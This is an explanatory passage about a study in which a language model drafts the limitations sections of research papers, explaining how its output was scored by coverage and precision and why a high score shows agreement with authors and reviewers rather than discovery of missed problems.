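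Al Azher and colleagues generated limitations by giving a language model a paper without its limitations section. In one version they also supplied relevant passages from 100 other papers, in case those discussed weaknesses of similar methods or data. These passages could help the model find known problems, such as a benchmark with faulty labels, but are less likely to help it find a confound specific to one experiment, such as the ban on third-person explanations in Berg and colleagues' prompt.

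They scored the output by having another model match it against the limitations that authors or reviewers had named:

coverage = named limitations that the tool also found / all named limitations

If authors and reviewers named 10 limitations and the tool found 6 of them, its coverage is 60%. The evaluation also measured the share of the tool's suggestions that matched a named limitation. This measure counts a suggestion that nobody else made as a mistake, even if it identifies a real missing control. A high score shows that a tool agrees with authors and reviewers, not that it finds what they both missed. For each new suggestion, readers have to check whether the problem it describes would produce the same result and whether the authors already tested for it.
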